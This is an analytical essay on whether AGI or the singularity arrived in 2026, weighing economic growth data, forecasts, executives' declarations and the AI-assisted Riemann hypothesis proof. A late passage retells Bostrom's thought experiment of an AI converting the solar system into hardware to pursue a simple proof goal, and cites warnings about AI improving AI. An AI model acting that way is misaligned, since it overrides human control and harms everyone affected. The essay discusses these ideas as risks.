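| 3% (the world in recent decades) | 23 years | 1.3 times as much |
| 10% (China in its fastest decades) | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% (Nordhaus's threshold) | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

The threshold has to apply to the world economy because a small country can pass it for ordinary reasons. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30% in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024 after companies began pumping oil off its coast.

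US growth in 2026 was good but far below either threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, fast enough to double in about 14.5 years. Hours worked were unchanged, so output per hour rose at the same rate, its fastest since 2020. A month earlier, Newsroom America (2026) had reported a first estimate of 3.6% for output per hour, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4%. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

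Some economists think such numbers mark the start of something bigger. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, believes productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". He argues that companies first spend years reorganizing around a new technology, which holds measured productivity down, and get the benefits later. He may well be right, but the 2026 figures are close to the average since 1947, and a return to normal after a slow decade would not be a singularity.

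Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. The firms risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match. This spending shows how much they expect from AI, but companies have invested heavily before in technologies that disappointed them.

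### Why growth could lag behind ability

**Bottlenecks.** As in AI research, the work left to people limits growth. If AI did 30% of the work in an economy instantly and for free, but every product still needed the other 70%, output could rise by at most 43% once workers had moved to the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years, that would add about 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth, which is remarkable but far from explosive. In Nordhaus's example, cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but once planes need no pilots, the supply of pilots no longer limits output at all. Growth may therefore stay moderate until machines can do almost everything, including physical work.

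The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in only 5.7% of US working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have been less than 6% higher. The share has probably grown since.

Regulation could slow a jump in economic growth. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months or years before anyone knew whether it was safe. Building permits, professional licenses and grid connections also take time that better software can't remove.

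GDP leaves out most of the value of things people get for free. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a historic achievement but would add almost nothing to GDP. If a chatbot gives away legal advice that used to cost $500, measured spending may fall. Nordhaus accepts that statistics miss some progress, as they did with cell phones, but argues that better technology inside companies should show up in what those companies produce. If AI made airlines and hospitals twice as efficient, the gain would eventually appear in their measured output.

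These arguments explain how AGI could exist for years without any visible effect on growth. They give less support for declaring a singularity without one. Kurzweil's best-known definition requires irreversible change, and it is hard to see what has changed irreversibly if output, work and daily life carry on much as before. Stanford takes a similar view and tracks economic measures because a transformation should ultimately show up in them. This seems right for any definition that refers to human life or society, but not for Vinge's or Good's, under which the decisive event happens in the machines and the economy may react later.

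Andrej Karpathy, as 吴 reports, doubts that there will be a visible turning point. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he argued that even computers and the iPhone had left no clear break in GDP, because each spread gradually and merged into the same steady growth. This fits US history, in which output per person grew by roughly 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, cars and the internet. But all those inventions still needed people to work with them. If AI and robots could do nearly every job, the shortage of workers that has limited growth until now would disappear, and past growth would be a poor guide. Karpathy's forecast is therefore more convincing for an AGI that does only mental work than for one that can also build houses and factories.

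### What forecasters expect from fast AI progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public to forecast US growth. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then one that assumed a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. This scenario requires more of AI than many definitions of AGI do.

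| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts implied that it would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than otherwise, with growth still below the US average of 4.1% for 1951 to 1973. They attributed the limited growth mostly to slow adoption, and compared AI with electricity and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

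Theoretical models allow for much faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite one by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. They also cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output for an automated economy to grow explosively.

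The economists' 3.5% growth forecast looks too low for the scenario they were given. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but by the late 2040s companies would have had almost twenty years to use machines that do most jobs as cheaply as people. But most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that it would have little effect on employment by 2026. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come, so better benchmarks won't resolve much of the dispute.

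### How many years of data a declaration needs

A modest speed-up takes a long time to confirm because growth varies from year to year. Suppose productivity growth averages 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A rise in the average to 5% would stand out after about one year, a rise to 4% after two or three, and a rise to 3% only after about nine. Even a confirmed speed-up may not last. Before it faded, the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

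A single year of 30% growth would be too large to be random variation, since world growth rarely strays more than a few percentage points from 3%, but it could be a one-off jump. Three such years in a row would more than double world output, which no recovery from a recession could do. Statisticians would then need about another year to revise the figures. A declaration that explosive growth has begun should therefore rest on about four years of data.

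Showing that growth is also still accelerating, as Nordhaus's model predicts, would require a second doubling of output in less than the 2.6 years the first took. That would take about five years of growth and another year for revisions. No year up to 2026 would count toward either total.

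## The claims of 2026 that AGI or the singularity had arrived

In 2026 the leaders of several technology companies said that AGI, superintelligence or the singularity had arrived. None published a test that a machine had passed. Their statements were short, and headlines sometimes overstated them.

### March: a billion-dollar company

On March 23, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Observatory Agent Phenomenology, *AGI/ASI Frontiers*, 2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he defined AGI in that interview as the ability to create a $1 billion company.

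This standard has the advantage that investors or buyers set the price, so nobody needs to appoint an examiner. But one lucky product is enough to meet it. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and the price didn't measure how many different things they could do. An AI agent that wrote one very popular app could meet the standard even if it were very bad at accounting.

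Huang evidently meant something narrower than human ability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an anonymous set of notes, he doubted in the same interview that 100,000 AI agents could build a company like Nvidia. People built Nvidia, so agents with the full range of human mental abilities should have some chance of building a company like it.

No AI was known to have met even the lower standard by September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that such a company would remain "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, built one.

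### September 3: did OpenAI declare AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was more tentative in the longer quotations in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and expected that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. The AGI Society quotes a firmer statement from his interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

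News reports differ on who made the claim. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, turns Brockman's opinion into a flat statement, while Live Science's headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributes the claim to the company.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally declared AGI. Its launch page calls Astra the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, also concluded that there had been no official declaration, and read Brockman's remarks as a historical claim about when an era began, rather than a report that Astra had passed a measurement. That reading fits what Brockman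 said at the briefing, though "I do think we're there" is plainly about the present. OpenAI's president believed AGI existed, but the company had not declared it. While the Microsoft contract still depended on AGI, that difference could have been worth billions of dollars.

It is also unclear what Brockman meant by "AGI". The Next Web writes that he used the definition "systems generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Sam Altman, his chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

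### September 6: "AGI has arrived"

Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI on Astra, and said OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center, who had called its site in Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company this time. According to Forrester, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

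On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The two statements are compatible, since a model can be dangerous enough to justify a slowdown without being AGI. Pachocki was writing about how well anyone can control and monitor such models.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good informal version of Legg's second stage and Chollet's criterion, though it compares Astra with a child rather than a typical adult. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI.

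Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg two further reasons for doubt. One was his own test, in which an AI moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. However, he had used GPT-5.6, an older model than the one Huang was talking about.

His other reason was the bond market. Investors who expect AI to raise economic growth should demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is one percentage point of interest for each extra point of growth. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra's release added little. He also cited a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. This is decent evidence that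 investors did not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence about what Astra could do, because AGI could exist for years before it had much effect on growth, and investors may be as wrong about AI as forecasters were.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Brockman and Huang had supplied no standard, so on September 10 the AGI Society, which runs the field's yearly conference, checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

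Some tests had been run on Astra itself. The results most relevant to paid work were OpenAI's figures of 41.4% on AutomationBench, where no agent had reached 10% in April, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, where the best agent had fully completed 24% of the public tasks in June. The second comparison may overstate Astra's gain if OpenAI counted partial credit. Still, the fourfold rise on AutomationBench's office workflows in five months is better support for Brockman's position than anything he said at the briefing, although Astra still missed more than half of the available marks on that test of routine office work.

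For other tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something its designers can't account for. Large language models may pass it too easily, because their designers can rarely trace any particular output, good or bad, to the design.

GPT models seem never to have taken a few of the tests on the list, so there are no results from older models to use. These tests include the coffee test, which needs a robot body, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine enrolls at a university and earns a degree the same way other students do.

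The society also warned against adding together the feats of different models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had only turned it into computer-checkable form and verified it. People who cited the proof as evidence that Astra was AGI were crediting Astra with another model's work.

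When impressive results arrive every week, it is easy to treat the achievements of different systems as if they belonged to one. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, Astra learned ARC Prize's games, OpenAI's internal model solved Navier–Stokes, and Claude later proved the Riemann hypothesis. A single system that did all four would seem far more general than the evidence shows any of these systems to be.

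Applying the rule takes some judgment when the models come from the same line. Astra can almost certainly pass the school exams that GPT-4 passed, because newer models have kept improving at them. It is less certain to imitate people well, because GPT-4.5 needed a careful description of a persona to fool most judges, and companies have little reason to preserve that skill. An old Turing-test result is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than an old exam score.

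### The argument that AGI already exists

Months before Huang's claim, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues had made a better case that AGI already exists. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of mental ability, and they argue that critics keep adding requirements that no person meets. In their view, a generally intelligent being may make mistakes, know nothing about some subjects, think differently from people, and be worse than the best experts in every field. We also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. Chen and colleagues argue that, by the same standard, a system that converses fluently, solves hard mathematics problems, writes programs and helps with research is generally intelligent.

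Much of this is persuasive. If a stranger did all those things in an afternoon, nobody would ask for further proof of general intelligence. The comparison is weak because we would also infer that the stranger had many abilities we hadn't seen, such as remembering the conversation next week, and that inference often fails for a machine.

*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, by the philosopher Edward Feser, appears to reply to this comment and argues that the academics' definition of intelligence is inadequate. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses his argument. More test results can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree about everything a model does and still differ over whether to call it intelligence.

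The reply that current models lack some abilities is easier to check. *A Definition of AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and the public evidence suggests that Astra still had this weakness. If general intelligence includes the basic abilities that nearly every healthy adult has, one such gap is enough to rule out current models as AGI, however good they are at mathematics.

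A medical case complicates this. In 1953 an operation left an American patient, Henry Molaison, almost unable to form new lasting memories of facts and events. His IQ remained above average, and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life and could not have managed a project.

A missing memory seems a good reason to deny that a system can do what people do, but not to deny that it is intelligent. Chen and his colleagues have a strong case if AGI means intelligence. Most of the tests that companies, forecasters and employers care about use a meaning closer to being able to do what people do.

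Forrester also holds that AGI has arrived, though only barely, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Its example is Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the harder list of tasks from his bet. Marcus did change standards, but Astra would probably have failed the definition he co-wrote too, because of its memory.

### Six months of mathematics

The singularity claims of November followed a run of mathematical results that few people had expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September, and on October 6 the company released hundreds of results. Williams counts 706, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722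 manuscripts, each solving a well-known problem.

On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many primes there are up to $x$. If the true number is $\pi(x)$, the hypothesis guarantees that

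$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ from 2,657 upward, where the $\pi$ on the right is the ordinary constant. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by about 38,000. The guaranteed limit at that point is about 1.1 million. Computers had checked many such cases, but no number of checked cases could rule out a larger error further on.

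Riemann had connected these errors to the zeta function. He hypothesized that all of the function's important zeros, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved, before Alpöge's announcement, that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. The earlier bound was 1/2, and mathematicians had never improved it by any fixed amount.

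Alpöge released the full proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after four checks:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, the standard Lean library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
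3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The result is therefore about as certain as a mathematical result can be, though hardly anyone understands it yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines.

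### What the Riemann proof shows, and about whom

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can make a decisive contribution to the hardest problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had tried to solve this problem for 167 years, so it is now much harder to argue that AI only solves famous problems that happen to suit it, as a skeptic could reasonably have suspected before. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavor.

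"Overtook" may be slightly too strong for a joint project. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he planned to combine two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By his timeline, he and Claude started from a competitor's discovery, an OpenAI result of October 6, and finished on November 16, in under six weeks. A person without Alpöge's training might have got nowhere with the same model. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was also working on a proof, without AI, but by his own account his 940-page manuscript was far from ready.

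The larger open question is how broad the model's abilities are. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that models which solve the hardest problems could still struggle to plan a wedding. Claude is a general-purpose model, so comparing it with Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is a weak reason to doubt its breadth. A better reason is that mathematics gives a machine exact feedback. Claude could test an argument in Lean and try again thousands of times if necessary, but there is no such test for whether a seating plan will suit a difficult family.

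In the same month, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with Astra. Other physicists contest it, according to VentureBeat. Settling the dispute will take longer than checking the Riemann proof, because even a consistent theory may be wrong about nature.

### "Welcome to the Singularity"

On November 22, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces the post. Musk gave no definition, and "unequivocal" is the least defensible word in his claim. If superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans in practically every mental task, a proof in number theory can't establish it, just as an Olympic sprint record can't show that someone is the best athlete in every sport.

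Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more careful. He wrote the same day that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. But he said the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not a lack of intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). These are large obstacles. A machine without the know-how for a job can't do it, which counts against it under nearly every test of AGI. Agents' Last Exam found that missing know-how was the main cause of failure in one leading agent. Experimentation is also the factor most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

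The education writer Stefan Bauschard, who had called Astra only "proto-AGI" in September, made a longer argument in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026). It lists the events of one week in November: the Riemann proof, proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of the same 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart, the quantum gravity proposal, Astra's identification of the likely artist of an 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes, and Wang's essay. The proofs are remarkable. Wang's essay shouldn't be on the list, because announcing that superintelligence is arriving is not evidence that it is. A week is also far too short to show that a change will last.

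VentureBeat concluded that this was not yet a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results. It added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but did not specify which one.

Within mathematics, though, something like Vinge's loss of predictability may have happened. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the proof. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The proof then moved betting markets on another famous problem, P versus NP, from a 5% chance of resolution before 2028 to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and 50% is an overreaction, but that the odds for 2029 and later are still too low.

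Most people mean more by the singularity than a change in one field. Musk's claim would have better support if forecasters had become similarly unable to predict changes in medicine, employment or economic growth.

### Why people treated the proof as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and said that people had named it in advance. The hypothesis owes much of its place in that debate to a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI given the harmless-looking task of proving it converts the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom was illustrating the danger of giving a powerful machine a simple goal, not proposing the proof as a test of ability. Claude found a proof without any such takeover.

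Yudkowsky's own argument is about the techniques behind the proof, which he expects to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not immediately deadly, but the same process could enrich it to that level.

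A target named in advance, such as the Riemann hypothesis, has an advantage as evidence because nobody can choose it after seeing which problems were solved. When OpenAI publishes more than 700 solutions at once, outsiders don't know how many other problems its models failed to solve, and the successes are likely to include some famous problem.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research. Results in both fields can be tested, but tests in AI research can take far more time and computing power. Lean can check a line of argument in moments on an ordinary computer, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. A model could therefore be superhuman at proofs but only modestly useful for improving its successors. The proof is a good reason to measure AI's contribution to AI research more closely, but it can't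 replace that measurement.

### Whether "AGI" means anything definite

Some experts reject the question of whether AGI has arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. But without such a definition, it seems just as meaningless to say that Astra has not achieved AGI as to say that it has.

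IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it* describes a panel on which one expert thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. The two could still have agreed completely about what current models can do. The article recommends that the term "AGI" usually come "with an asterisk, and a benchmark".

A defender of the term can reply that many useful words are vague. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, Deep Blue clearly wasn't AGI, and a single machine that could do everything people can do clearly would be. On this view, the systems of 2026 are borderline cases.

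People who draw the line for baldness in different places still agree about which of two men has less hair, but people who define AGI differently may disagree about which of two machines is closer to it. One model might learn unfamiliar games faster while another does more office work, so the first would be closer by Chollet's definition and the second by OpenAI's. This makes "AGI" ambiguous as well as vague, and further progress by one model won't resolve the disagreement until that model meets every definition.

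*The Relativity of AGI* and the comparison of definitions by Aguilera Briones, both from 2026, support this view, since each finds that whether AGI has arrived depends on choices the term leaves open. If that is right, the claim that AGI has arrived is incomplete unless the person making it names a definition.

### Who wrote the standard, and who gains

The six principles of Morris and colleagues are for judging what a definition contains. The audit that Aguilera Briones proposes covers where a definition comes from and how people use it, with questions about authorship, certification, revision and profit. The following paragraphs apply that audit to the declarations of 2026.

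| Declaration | Standard | Who judged | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 23 | Able to create a $1 billion company | Huang | Nvidia sells AI chips |
| Brockman, September 3 | None stated | Brockman, who left the rest to users | OpenAI sells Astra |
| Huang, September 6 | None stated | Huang | Nvidia sells the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI |
| Musk, November 22 | None stated | Musk | His companies develop a rival model |

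The question about revision is the most revealing for Huang. He stated a standard in March and left it out in September, and nobody had the authority to hold him to it. Musk was praising a competitor's work, so simple advertising is a less likely motive, although an owner of AI companies can also gain when investors believe that AI in general has become superintelligent.

People with an interest in a claim can still be right. Nvidia's chief executive probably knows more about AI than most of his critics, and OpenAI's president had seen more of Astra than any outsider. The critics have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a public reputation that depend on AI falling short, and ARC Prize builds tests to find what AI still can't do. The audit shows where independent evidence is needed most, and all four declarations lacked it.

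The Riemann proof would pass the same audit. Volunteers had written the formal statement into a public library before Claude proved it, people outside Anthropic checked the proof with several independent programs, and Alpöge could not change what counted as success. Anthropic's large stake in the result did not affect the verdict.
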